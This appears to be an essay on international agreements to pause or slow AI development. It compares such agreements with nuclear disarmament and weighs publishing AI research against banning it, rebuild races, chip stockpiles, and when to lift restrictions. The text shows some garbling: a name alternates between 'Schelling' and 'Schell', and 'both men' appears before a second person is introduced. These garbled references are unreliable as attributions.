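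In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, imagines a dozen or so disarmed countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice and to attack one another's nuclear facilities. In a crisis, each would fear that the others had already begun rebuilding, and whoever finished first could use its few bombs to stop the rest. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. He allowed that countries might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament, but he worried most about the outbreak of a major war.

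Both men took it for granted that several countries could rebuild. They disagreed about what would happen while one was ahead of the others.

Public AI research gives every country the equivalent of Schell's blueprints and equations, but not of his factories. The United States has much larger data centres than China, so it could quickly match a Chinese breach, while China would struggle to match an American one. Most other countries could match neither. China would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on American data centres before it signed anything.

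Countries must also believe that the other side would restart if they cheated. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, the leader might prefer to let the cheater overtake it. In Gan's scenario where racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader's threat to restart isn't credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement works for only about four months. The people most worried about AI therefore have the most trouble using Schell's argument.

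Open-weight models weaken Schelling's argument too. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whom Ford also discusses, warned that a few hidden bombs would matter far more in a world with no others than in one where both sides had many. After an AI halt, everyone would still have capable open-weight models, and could use them to find and repair flaws in software before a somewhat better model exploited them. The first country to finish a new model would therefore have less of an advantage over its rivals than the first to rebuild a bomb in a world without any.

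That protection is limited, because existing models might be little use against a much stronger one, and a country in a hurry could use the same models to write training code and generate data. It could also have enormous numbers of chips available. A list of research questions about the AI Futures Project's plan, *Plan A*, reports Tom Davidson's objection that computing power built up during a slowdown would be "dry tinder" that governments could quickly redirect if the deal collapsed. Data centres are also large and hard to hide, so they would be obvious targets in a crisis.

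The chips would therefore do more than the published models to make Schelling's race likely. With working data centres, the first country could finish rebuilding advanced AI in days or weeks. If countries had dismantled their chips and chip factories and needed a decade to replace them, nobody would have to decide anything in the first week of a crisis.

### Publishing the research or banning it

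The plan that Davidson criticised is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is about as good as the top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's term for this, a "verified slowdown".

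Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. Anyone could read the training code and study the designs, and outsiders could run the same experiments as the companies' own researchers. The weights would stay locked up, even from those researchers.

An employee of METR, writing in the blog Planned Obsolescence, explains why public research would help inspectors. For a recent report on the risks at AI companies, METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" If the research were public, engineers at rival companies could look for problems themselves. Governments would also find it easier to agree on rules, since independent scientists could examine the evidence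 behind them.

The companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR employee thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely.

Governments also could not take back a method once it was published. Any secret project, and any country outside the deal, would learn it as soon as the inspectors did. The plan's designers guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, compared with 14% if governments kept the researchers inside sealed data centres and let no information out. They still prefer openness because bad regulation worries them more than secret projects do. To limit leaks, they would restrict the search for new methods and let AI improve mainly through extra chips, which can't leak.

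That restriction matters a great deal. If methods improved threefold a year for ten years and everyone could read about them, 16 H100s could do what 945,000 do now, which is nearly the capacity of Colossus 2. At 1.9-fold a year, the rate that Patel and Han's tests on small models imply, 16 chips could do what about 9,800 do now. If members added chips instead of improving methods, they would avoid this problem, but a member that cheated would have more chips to use.

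The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win at less than 10% in its scenario, because the project would have to stay hidden and advance quickly. A reader replied that China could gain from cheating even if its project failed, since the deal would have slowed the Americans down. Poor odds don't deter a government that loses nothing by cheating, so the deal also needs to penalize failed attempts.

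The MIRI draft would ban much of the research that Plan A would publish. The ban suits a full halt because inspectors can enforce one without knowing the latest methods, since they mostly have to check that nobody is doing a large training run. Slower development under Plan A requires them to judge whether an unfamiliar system is safe, which is far harder to do in secret, so openness suits it better. But the ban would leave outside scientists with less evidence to check a claim, at the end of the halt, that advanced AI had become safe to build.

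Either design could use everything that is already public, since inspectors lose nothing by discussing methods that everyone knows. Governments could also publish new safety research and show new training methods only to a small group of inspectors from both countries. This compromise would be hard to maintain, because the same result often makes AI both safer and more capable, and inspectors can remember what they have seen.

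### When to lift the restrictions

Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI, and a single development project that the whole world could monitor.

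The halt would never end if controls on the spread of AI had to make the existing open-weight models disappear first. Governments could more sensibly ask whether society can cope with those models and whether the owners of stronger models can keep them from being stolen.

Finke considers relaxing the limits after a period without serious AI incidents, but notes that somebody who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose. Open-weight models without safeguards would make this easy. Also, a decade without serious incidents involving old models would be weak evidence that new ones were safe.

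None of the eight earlier agreements Finke examined lists conditions for ending it once its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out how a country can leave. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement lapse. A member could leave sooner with four months' notice, mainly in case an outsider got enough chips to catch up.

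A threat from outsiders has ended an arms treaty before. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which were parties to it.

Four months' notice would be much too long if a member had cheated. In Gan's example, a leader that had to wait that long before restarting could rely on the agreement only until about the fourth month, so the treaty would need a faster procedure for proven breaches. A five-year term would also require much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes, or a limit on new chips.

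Since published research survives a halt, a government that joined could later resume development without starting from nothing. This makes an agreement easier both to join and to leave. Outsiders could use the same research, so members would have to keep measuring the best AI outside the agreement. If an outsider came close to the level at which members had stopped, members would have to cut off its supply of chips, persuade it to join, or restart before it overtook them.
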